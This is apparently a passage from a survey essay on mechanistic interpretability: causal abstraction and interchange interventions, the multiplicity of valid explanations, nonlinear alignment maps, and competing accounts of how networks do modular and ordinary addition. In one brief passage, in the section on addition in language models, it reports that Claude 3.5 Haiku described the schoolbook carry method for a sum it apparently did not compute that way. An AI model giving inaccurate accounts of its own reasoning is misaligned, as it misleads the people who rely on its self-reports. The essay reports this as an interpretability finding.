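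A list of indicators is useful only if there is a fact about whether a system has each property, and that depends partly on how we individuate computations. For example, recurrent processing theory holds that consciousness requires later stages of processing to feed back into earlier ones. Within a single pass, a language model's layers run in order without looping back. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that a network without loops can reproduce what a looping network does, for as many steps as it has layers. Whether the model has the indicator therefore depends on whether "recurrent" describes a physical arrangement or a series of computations that different arrangements can carry out. More measurements of the model won't settle this, and the theory's defenders would have to say which they mean.

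The bottleneck raises a similar question about what counts as one unit. About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, while estimates for human working memory are usually three or four items. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache think 25 is too high, because several tokens often describe one idea. Butlin and his co-authors worry that it may be too low, because it leaves out concepts that have no token. To decide between them, researchers would need a way of counting concepts that doesn't depend on the designers' choice of vocabulary.

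## How to test whether a network implements an algorithm

The main method for testing claims about algorithms in neural networks is causal abstraction. It relaxes Chalmers's requirement of separate parts by letting researchers choose any combination of units to stand for a variable of the algorithm. But changing that combination must affect the network's output in the same way that changing the variable would affect the algorithm's output.

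### Copying a state from one run into another

Suppose someone claims that a network adds three numbers by first adding $a$ and $b$ and then adding $c$. The test has five steps:

1. Write the algorithm as variables with arrows between them. Here, arrows run from $a$ and $b$ to an intermediate variable $S=a+b$, and from $S$ and $c$ to the output, $S+c$.
2. Choose an alignment map, which specifies the state of the network that stands for $S$.
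3. Run the network on two inputs, a base such as (1, 2, 3) and a source such as (4, 5, 2). According to the algorithm, $S$ is 3 in the base run and 9 in the source run.
4. Run the base input again, but overwrite the state that stands for $S$ with its value from the source run. This is an interchange intervention.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

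A rival algorithm that first computes $T=b+c$ gives the same sum for every input. But copying $T$ from the source run should give 1 + 7 = 8, so the intervention can distinguish two algorithms that ordinary runs cannot.

Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{\text{interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all interventions tried}}.$$

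For example, a network might have two hidden units, $u_1=a+b$ and $u_2=c$, and output $u_1+u_2$. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, there are eight possible inputs and 64 pairs of base and source inputs.

| Algorithm | State copied | Matches | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $a+b$ | $u_1$ | 64 of 64 | 100% |
| First $b+c$ | $u_1$ | 24 of 64 | 37.5% |
| First $b+c$ | $u_2$ | 32 of 64 | 50% |
| First $b+c$ | both units | 32 of 64 | 50% |

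The scores of 50% come from coincidence. Copying $u_2$, for instance, gives the output that the second algorithm predicts whenever $b$ is the same in both runs. No other map would make this algorithm fit, because $b$ cannot be recovered from the network's hidden state. The hidden state is (1, 0) for both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), while $b+c$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

A network could have three hidden units that copy $a$, $b$ and $c$, and an output that adds them. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100% whether we take the first two units together to stand for $S = a + b$ or the last two to stand for $T = b + c$. This is Quine's question about whether "dogs chase" or "chase cats" is the real unit, and here the sensible answer seems to be that the network adds all three numbers at once.

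In larger networks, a variable may correspond to a direction instead of a set of units. Researchers therefore use an invertible alignment map $\phi$ that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as the same number of new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to $S$, copy those from the source run, keep the rest from the base run, and convert back:

$$h_{\text{new}}=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi_S(h_{\text{source}}),\;\phi_{\text{rest}}(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

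The simplest $\phi$ leaves the units as they are. A linear $\phi$ can pick out directions in activation space, and a nonlinear one can pick out almost anything. In distributed alignment search, researchers train $\phi$ instead of guessing it, adjusting it until interventions on the network produce the outputs expected from the algorithm.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies for finding an algorithm in a network. The first is to find a circuit that gives the same outputs as the whole network when everything else is removed, and then interpret its units. The second is to start from a candidate algorithm and search for network states that match its variables, judging each match by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Méloux and colleagues tested whether either strategy leads to a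 single answer, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

Their main example is a network that computes exclusive or with two hidden layers of three units each. They ran every possible circuit in it on its own and kept those that made no errors. For each of these circuits, they listed, layer by layer, the logic gates (such as AND or OR) that each unit could be computing, given some way of dividing its activations into 0s and 1s. For the other strategy, they took two algorithms that build exclusive or from simpler gates and tried to match those gates with every set of units.

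| What passed the test | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute exclusive or without error | 85 |
| Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpretations of all circuits together | 45,543 |
| Algorithms with an IIA of 100%, out of two tried | 2 |
| Locations for those two algorithms | 159 |

These counts leave out the trivial alternative of swapping the names 0 and 1. They also leave out interpretations in which several units together act as one gate, so the true number is higher.

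Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or different places. Most of the explanations they found are incompatible by this definition, which is rather strict about places. If one layer computes a value and the next layer passes it on, two researchers who each find the value in a different layer are both right, yet the definition can count their explanations as incompatible. Some of the variety among interpretations may also come from forcing graded activations into two classes, which is how $h_1$ could be read as either an AND gate or an OR gate.

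But neither point explains away the two algorithms. They posit different intermediate steps, and both passed with a perfect score.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks with two to five units in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one location for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

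The number of explanations fell, however, when networks with three units per layer had to compute more logic gates at once. It fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. Language models are far larger than these networks but also do far more, so the two trends predict opposite changes in the number of explanations, and nobody can extrapolate from them with confidence.

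Exhaustive search is impossible in large networks, but Méloux and colleagues managed to search part of a bigger one. They trained a network with two layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They then searched the last few layers separately and found 3,209 circuits. Any circuit for the first part of the network can be joined to any of these, and by their definition the entire first part counts as a circuit, so the whole network has at least 3,209. This shows that a network trained on realistic data can still have many circuits, although the part they searched was as small as before.

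They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why. That's fair, but it doesn't establish how many explanations a large model has. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can have more than one alignment map between them, whatever the network's size. This suggests that the multiplicity follows from the definition, at least for where the algorithm is located in the network.

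### Maps that do the algorithm's work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. If researchers may use any invertible alignment map, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
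2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each variable of the algorithm a place, in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

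Sutter and colleagues proved that language models with random weights almost certainly meet the second assumption, if one ignores rounding. They also found no two inputs with the same activations among 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network. But a layer can fail the assumption by discarding information. The network above with $u_1=a+b$ fails it, which is why no map could make that network match the algorithm that starts with $b+c$.

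The proof relies on the fact that a countable set of inputs produces only countably many points in a space of activations, leaving infinitely many others unused. The map gives each point that does occur new coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify the input. Whichever coordinate stands for the variable $S$, one can "read" $S$ from it by looking up the input and calculating $S$. An intervention combines coordinates from two different runs, and no input produces such a combination. The map can therefore send it to any unused point, and the third assumption guarantees that some of these points produce the output the algorithm predicts.

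The network with three copying units shows how little this requires of the network. An absurd algorithm for adding three whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ first multiplies $a$ by $b$, then adds $a+b+c-ab$ to the product. It always gives the right sum. If we copy the product from (4, 5, 2) into a run on (1, 2, 3), the algorithm predicts 20 + 4 = 24. To make the network agree, we pick a hidden state that whole-number inputs never produce and whose sum is 24, such as (8.1, 7.9, 8), and stipulate that the combined coordinates stand for that state. The network then outputs 24 without multiplying anything, because we did the multiplication when we built the map.

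Chalmers's repaired version of Putnam's argument works in much the same way, but it uses a record of every input instead of the second assumption. Sutter's theorem is narrower because it covers only algorithms that give the same outputs as the network.

### Untrained models that pass

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on real networks. One experiment used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

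Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the two largest sizes had learned the task. Yet with nonlinear maps, they reached an IIA of about 100% even on untrained models of every size, which have random weights and can't continue any sentence sensibly. This is possible because IIA is measured on runs with an intervention, and the map can steer those runs to the right name whatever the model would do by itself. The maps also had ample capacity, since they could use half of a layer's coordinates to represent one yes-or-no variable. For the smallest untrained model, training the map made little progress for thousands of steps and then suddenly succeeded, so the map itself seems to have learned the task.

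Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect score on the largest model only once it was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly as the model improved. Sutter and colleagues admit that this inclines them toward linear maps but that they cannot formally justify this preference. Their scores were also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can perform some of the computation themselves.

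In another experiment, small networks had to judge whether two pairs of items agreed, meaning that the items matched within both pairs or differed within both. One proposed algorithm copied the first item into a variable. The theorem should apply to this algorithm, but its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues used only 1,000 training examples, a nonlinear map scored over 99% on those examples. A map that worked in general was apparently too complicated to learn. So although some map can fit any algorithm to any network, researchers can't always find it.

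### The dispute over misleading directions

Researchers had already argued about whether a successful intervention could mislead them when the map is linear. Sutter and colleagues recount that Aleksandar Makelov and others warned in 2023 of "interpretability illusions", in which editing a direction that seems to hold a variable changes a model's behavior by activating a different, normally dormant pathway.

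For example, suppose a network has three units, $w$, $d$ and $q$. Both $w$ and $d$ are 1 when a sentence has a plural subject and −1 when it has a singular one, while $q$ is always 0. The network predicts a plural verb if $w+2q$ is positive and a singular verb if it is negative. It uses $w$, ignores $d$, and would respond to $q$ if $q$ changed.

A researcher now tests the direction that mixes $d$ and $q$ equally. The value along this direction tracks whether the subject is plural because $d$ does. Copying that value from a plural sentence into a singular one moves $d$ from −1 to 0 and $q$ from 0 to 1. The total $w+2q$ becomes −1 + 2 = 1, and the network predicts a plural verb. The reverse exchange makes it predict a singular verb, so the IIA is 100%. But the direction combines $d$, which the rest of the network doesn't use, with $q$, which never varies on ordinary sentences, so it has no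 influence on the network's predictions for those sentences.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating interventions and depend on what one means by a cause. Méloux and colleagues report that the reply also defends the explanations as useful for predicting and controlling the model. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop causal abstraction for neural networks, co-wrote both the warning and the reply. The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile. Changing the direction in the example does control the verb, even though the network doesn't use that direction when it reads ordinary sentences. People who say that a network implements an algorithm usually mean that it works that way on ordinary inputs, which would be false here.

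*Parasite Features* (2026) develops this worry for causal abstraction. It gives theoretical conditions under which linear maps link causally unrelated features so that they jointly imitate a variable of the proposed algorithm. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations, the most restricted linear maps, missed meaningful representations in harder tasks, while more flexible linear maps made spurious findings more likely.

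### Restricting the map

The obvious response to Sutter's theorem is to forbid complicated maps, and most researchers already use linear ones. Apart from the theorem, linear maps make sense because a layer typically begins by multiplying the activations it receives by weights, so it can immediately use information that a linear map can extract. If extracting a variable takes a long nonlinear calculation, the network would have to do a similar calculation before it could use the variable.

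However, a network has many layers and may well do that calculation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the sequence in a plainly nonlinear "onion" arrangement. It reports no known example, as of August 2025, of a full-scale language model storing a variable nonlinearly and using it, though some variables, such as the days of the week, need more than one dimension. It also notes that neuroscientists, who often use linear maps to study brains, disagree about whether these are too strict or too permissive. *Parasite Features* cites more recent evidence that language models' representations may not all be linear, and recommends more flexible maps where simple ones fail, with careful checks for spurious pathways.

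A variable that seems to need a nonlinear map may also be the wrong variable. Disc color seemed to need one in the Othello network, but Nanda and colleagues found that a linear map could recover whether a disc was "mine", meaning that it belonged to the player about to move. Insisting on linearity led to a better description here, but it would have been a mistake if the network had really used color.

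Restricting the allowed maps can also favor one description for no good reason, as in the dispute over whether the exclusive-or network computes with a count, $h_1$, or with "at least one", $h_1-h_2$. If any invertible linear map is allowed, both descriptions have an IIA of 100%. If only rotations are allowed, "count" passes and "at least one" does not, because rotations keep the coordinates perpendicular and the second description uses $h_1-h_2$ and $h_2$, which are not perpendicular. But neither side had claimed anything about angles. Requiring each variable to have its own units also favors "count". One could defend this requirement because each unit applies its own nonlinear function, but in this network the function in $h_1$ never changes anything, since the sum of the inputs is never negative.

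Some theorists write restrictions into their definitions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* counts something as a representation only if linear maps of limited size can identify the output from each layer's state. This makes comparisons between networks manageable, but a definition can't show that networks store information this way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains why the basic definition of causal abstraction doesn't supply a restriction. If an algorithm matches a network under one description of the network's states, it also matches under any description related to the first by an invertible map. The definition treats all these descriptions alike, so a reason to prefer one has to come from outside the definition.

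### Success on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues suggest that a map should also work on inputs unlike those used to train it. The map in their proof amounts to a lookup table with an entry for every input, which they describe as extreme overfitting. Requiring a map to generalize in this way needs no special assumption about neural networks, because a hypothesis in any science should predict cases its author had not seen.

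Whether the names in the test sentences also appeared in training makes a large difference. In the main experiment with Juana and Kristi, the sentences were new but the names were not. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that had not appeared in training, even complicated maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still scored 100%, and linear maps scored fairly high. So the test distinguished a model that had learned something from one that hadn't, but only when the names were new. What counts as new is partly a choice, and the best guide is the algorithm being tested. An algorithm that depends only on the order of the names should work for any names.

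Under Botha's Novelty and External Evidence Conditions, a claim needs evidence beyond the data it was meant to explain, which leads to the same requirement. In distributed alignment search, researchers train the map on the results of interchange interventions, so those results are part of the data that the claim was built on, even though they go beyond a list of inputs and outputs. A high IIA on similar interventions therefore adds little evidence. Testing on new names adds more, because the results could have contradicted the claim, as they did for the untrained model.

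### Penalties for complexity

One could also accept complicated maps but trust them less. This is reasonable because a map that carries out the algorithm itself has to contain instructions for doing so, which make its description longer. Sutter and colleagues found that the complexity a map needs is informative. On the largest Pythia model, only maps with several layers matched the algorithm early in training, but maps with one or two layers eventually did too.

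It is hard to decide how heavily to penalize a map for complexity. Researchers faced the same problem with powerful probes years earlier, and they proposed measuring how well a probe can memorize, plotting accuracy against complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe the probe. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these settled the matter, and there is no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. A penalty can therefore rule out a map that is thousands of times longer than its rival, but it shouldn't decide close cases. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it involves one more unit, and they found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks.

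### Networks with a known answer

Untrained networks are a good control for alignment maps, as they are for probes and sparse autoencoders. But because this control doesn't favor any particular algorithm, it can't be used to choose between two algorithms that both match the trained network and fail on the untrained one.

Sutter and colleagues ran a more informative check on networks whose algorithm they had chosen themselves. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ each be true or false. Two formulas always give the same answer:

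$$(p\text{ and }q)\text{ or }(q\text{ and }r)\;=\;q\text{ and }(p\text{ or }r).$$

The left side suggests an algorithm that works out two "and" statements and combines them. The right side suggests one that works out $q$ and "$p$ or $r$". Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first algorithm, by performing interchange interventions during training and rewarding the outputs that this algorithm predicts. They trained others in the same way to use the second. Then they tested both algorithms on each network, in the layer where they had trained in the variables:

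| Algorithm trained in | IIA for that algorithm, linear map | IIA for the rival, linear map | IIA for either, nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "and" statements | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| $q$ and "$p$ or $r$" | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

The test identified the right algorithm both times with linear maps, but with nonlinear maps the wrong algorithm also passed. The maps were scored on inputs not used in training, so testing on new inputs of the same kind is not enough to rule out a false algorithm.

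This is the best evidence for linear maps because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of how networks ought to store information. But it does depend on a choice made in the experiment. To train an algorithm into a network, Sutter and colleagues had to decide where its variables would go, and they assigned each one to particular units, where a linear map would almost certainly find them. The experiment therefore shows that linear maps can find an algorithm stored in a simple form. It doesn't show whether ordinary training stores algorithms in that form, and the restriction to linear maps was supposed to settle this.

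A fairer test would need networks that learned to use a known algorithm without anyone choosing the units. If none are available, researchers can look for evidence that wasn't used to fit the map. In the example with the misleading direction, the IIA was perfect, but the intervention set $q$ to 1, a value it never has on real sentences, and the weights show that nothing reads $d$. Either fact would have counted against the claim without anyone having to decide which maps to allow.

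## Networks that add, and the rival accounts of how they do it

When a network learns to add from examples, nobody chooses which of its units will do the adding. Most research on such networks concerns addition modulo a number $p$, where a sum that reaches $p$ starts again from 0, as the hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. Researchers understand this task completely and can run a network on all $p^2$ possible questions, but they have still arrived at several accounts of how such networks add.

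### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorized these pairs, but took about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the others right.

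On their account, the network places each number on a circle. The number $a$ goes at the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The network then finds the position of the sum using two identities from trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

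Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is right.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with $k=1$, each step around the circle is 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles sum to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The first identity gives the cosine of that angle as $(-0.22)(-0.90)-(-0.97)(-0.43)\approx-0.22$. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbors, 1 and 3, each score 0.62, and the rest score below zero.

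In addition modulo 113, a single wave of frequency 1 would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbors 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds up the scores from five frequencies. The five waves all peak together only at the right answer.

A weighted sum of these five waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, its performance improved slightly. This is good evidence that the network uses circles, but weaker evidence of how it adds two positions.

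### Adding by averaging

A small change in a network's design seems to change how it adds. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention, which combines information from different positions in the input in proportions that depend on the input. In the second, they held the proportions constant. They concluded that the first network adds by rotation, which they call the clock algorithm, and that the second uses what they call the pizza algorithm.

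The pizza algorithm also starts with two points on a circle, but it takes their average:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\;\sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two points. Their midpoint lies on a line through the center, at half the angle of the sum, and every pair with the same answer has its midpoint on the same line. The network therefore only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in. It does this by doubling the angle, which leads to the score

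$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor makes the score depend on how far apart the two numbers are. Modulo 7 with $k=1$, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2. A clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, while a pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3. The score for 6 + 3 is lower because 6 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the center, where all the lines cross.

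Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into measurements:

| Measurement | Ordinary attention ("clock") | Constant attention ("pizza") |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

Gradient symmetry measures whether small changes to the two inputs affect the scores in the same way. They should do so in a pizza, which uses only the average, but not in a clock, where the effect of changing one input depends on the other. Distance irrelevance is close to 1 if the score of the right answer doesn't depend on how far apart the numbers are. Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the network with constant attention. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the resulting scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

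The difference plausibly arises because the clock algorithm has to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary hidden units can compute, since $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. When Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept, they found a fairly sharp transition between the two algorithms.

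But some networks may use a clock for certain circles and a pizza for others. *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) describes training as a path from one algorithm to the next, with the network occupying one at a time. A network that uses two at once would not fit this description. Other networks may use neither. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular codes by Zhong's strict standard. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these to later work.

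They also established that the pizza network doubles the angle by running every input and examining the output of the layer responsible. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how the layer does it. Its units jointly approximate an integral, much as one can estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. This account is compatible with the pizza algorithm because it describes how the network carries out one of the steps.

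### One algorithm behind both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about reconstructing a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Mathematicians call each of these lists a coset, and only 10 is on both.

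A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks would have to use an approximate version of the method. Modulo 66, a unit that follows a wave of frequency 11 responds equally to all multiples of 6. Modulo 67, a similar unit responds almost equally to 0, 6 and 12, then gradually less to later multiples of 6. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a rough list of candidates, and a few frequencies together identify it. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

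The tests covered networks with one to four layers, including both of Zhong's designs and plain networks without attention. In the first layer, nearly every unit's output closely followed a simple wave in each input. For addition modulo 66, where exact cosets are available, the networks more often learned frequencies that produce exact cosets than frequencies that don't.

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard graph-search method, which programmers can implement with different data structures. If "clock" and "pizza" name two ways of carrying out the abstract algorithm, each description can be correct for some networks while the abstract one is correct for all of them. Accepting the abstract algorithm still leaves open whether a given network rotates or averages.

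### Whether any trained network is a clock

Later in 2025, largely the same team argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the networks don't differ in this way. They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the totals entering the hidden units. A clock in Zhong's sense has already added the angles by then, so the points for one frequency should lie on a circle, whereas a pizza has averaged them, so the points should fill a disc. Both networks had discs, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variation.

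They then trained hundreds of networks and compared which inputs each unit responded to most strongly. In both of Zhong's designs, units usually responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, as expected of the pizza algorithm. The values of Zhong's two measurements also overlapped between the designs, so neither measurement was always enough to identify a network's design.

This evidence could remove the disagreement, because it concerns the step where clocks and pizzas differ. It is strong evidence against Zhong's description of the network with ordinary attention. It is weaker evidence against Nanda's original account, which says that attention and the hidden units compute the sum together and so doesn't require the circle to be finished before the hidden units.

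But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go too far when they say the two designs are very close on every measure. In their own comparison of gradient symmetry, the two designs differ by 0.78, while the most different pair differs by 1.35. They also find that attention performs a weak nonlinear step, and that some units in the networks with ordinary attention contain a term that depends directly on $a+b$. A disc that accounts for 99% of the variation can still leave out something that affects how the network responds to small changes. The evidence fits a range of mixtures better than either two separate kinds of network or a single kind.

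Their broader claim of universality is also weaker than it sounds. A network that receives the two inputs side by side, without first adding or averaging them, has a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same algorithm because a disc is a flattened torus and all of these networks map a torus to a circle. But a point on the torus only gives each input's position on its own circle, and the map from there to the position of the sum is modular addition itself. So at this level, the claim is that the networks add numbers they have placed on circles. This is informative, since they could have stored the numbers differently, but it explains little about how they add.

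Whether a network seems to use circles can depend on how researchers order the numbers it works with. Some had concluded that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime need waves of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was an artifact of arranging the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from $3^0$. Since $2=3^2$ and $6=3^3$, adding the exponents gives the product of 2 and 6, which is $3^5=5$. With the numbers in this order, multiplication becomes addition on a circle with six positions. The networks then turn out to use only a few frequencies, so the earlier analysis had missed a simple description.

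### Two algorithms for combining shuffles

Modular addition is an example of group multiplication. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 shuffles of five cards form a group, and a network can learn to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks do this by a generalization of the rotation algorithm. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. On their account, the network turns the two shuffles into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network in 2024. They found units that sort shuffles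 into cosets, such as all the shuffles that move a certain card to a certain position, and argued instead that the network finds the answer by combining information about which cosets the shuffles belong to.

Card shuffles show why the same data could suggest both accounts. A shuffle can be represented by a matrix of zeros and ones, with a column for each starting position and a row for each final position. The entry in column 1 and row 2 is 1 if the shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position 2. The shuffles that do this form a coset, so the entry also shows whether a shuffle belongs to that coset. Multiplying two of these matrices therefore amounts to reasoning with cosets. For example, if the first shuffle moves a card from position 1 to position 2, and the second moves whatever is in position 2 to position 3, the card ends up in position 3. Evidence that a network's units contain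 such matrix entries therefore supports both accounts equally well.

The accounts differ for other matrices, whose entries take many values. A unit that tests for a coset should respond equally to every shuffle in it, but a unit that holds a general matrix entry need not. Individual units' responses are therefore better evidence than a good overall fit to the matrices, and they favored Stander's account. McCracken and colleagues treat the question as settled in Stander's favor, but they have an interest in that result because their approximate cosets would extend it to other groups.

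Later work suggests that neither account was complete. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues tried to turn explanations of these networks into proofs about their accuracy. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee that a network is usually right without running it on every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone, so they proposed a fuller one that draws on both. For shuffles of five cards, it let them guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The explanation could still be true of the remaining networks, since the proof might just be too crude, but there is less evidence that it is.

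### Addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition, without a modulus, from text that is mostly about other things. The three best-known accounts of how they add seem incompatible.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that models store a number as a point on a helix. The point encodes the number's size and its position on several circles, one of which repeats every 10 numbers and so records the last digit. They propose that the model uses the clock algorithm to turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues instead found a collection of simple heuristics. Each is a unit that detects some pattern, such as an input within a certain range, and raises the scores of the answers that fit.

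Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they produce 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1, which it did not appear to have used.

| Account | Models | Method | How much it explains |
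|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Fitting a formula to internal states, with interventions | At some layers, 9 numbers fit the final position's state better than 27 general-purpose ones |
| Heuristics | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J | Finding a circuit and classifying its units | Most of the model's accuracy on arithmetic |
| Rough and exact paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Tracing the influence of features on single prompts, with interventions | Gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts tried, on all subjects |

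These figures measure different things, so we can't use them to tell which account explains the most. Differences between models don't explain why the helix and heuristics accounts disagree, since both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B.

Much of it comes from describing one mechanism at different levels of detail. Suppose that ten units each respond to sums ending in a different digit. Let $n_d$ be 1 when the sum ends in $d$ and 0 otherwise. Then

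$$\Big(\sum_d n_d\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\;\;\sum_d n_d\sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\Big)$$

is the position of the sum on the circle of ten. Someone who looks at each unit finds ten heuristics, and someone who looks at the whole group finds a circle. Anthropic's exact path also corresponds to this circle, while its rough path corresponds to the part of the helix that records size.

There is direct evidence that the accounts overlap. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the kinds of features Anthropic had found in Claude, and found single units for them, including one that tracks the last digit of the sum and another that tracks the tens digit. It noted that Nikankin and colleagues had already found such units. So the heuristics and the paths are probably similar mechanisms in different models.

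A real disagreement remains over how the model gets from the two inputs to the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark say the crux of the clock algorithm is computing the helix for $a+b$, and they take the presence of that helix as compelling evidence that the model uses this algorithm. But the pizza algorithm also ends with the sum's position on a circle, and a table of memorized sums could too. The helix therefore shows how the model stores the result, but not that the model computed it by rotation.

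### Counting months in tens

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) settled a similar disagreement by experiment in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model stores the months in a circle, so one might expect it to answer by moving six places around that circle. Alternatively, it could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February.

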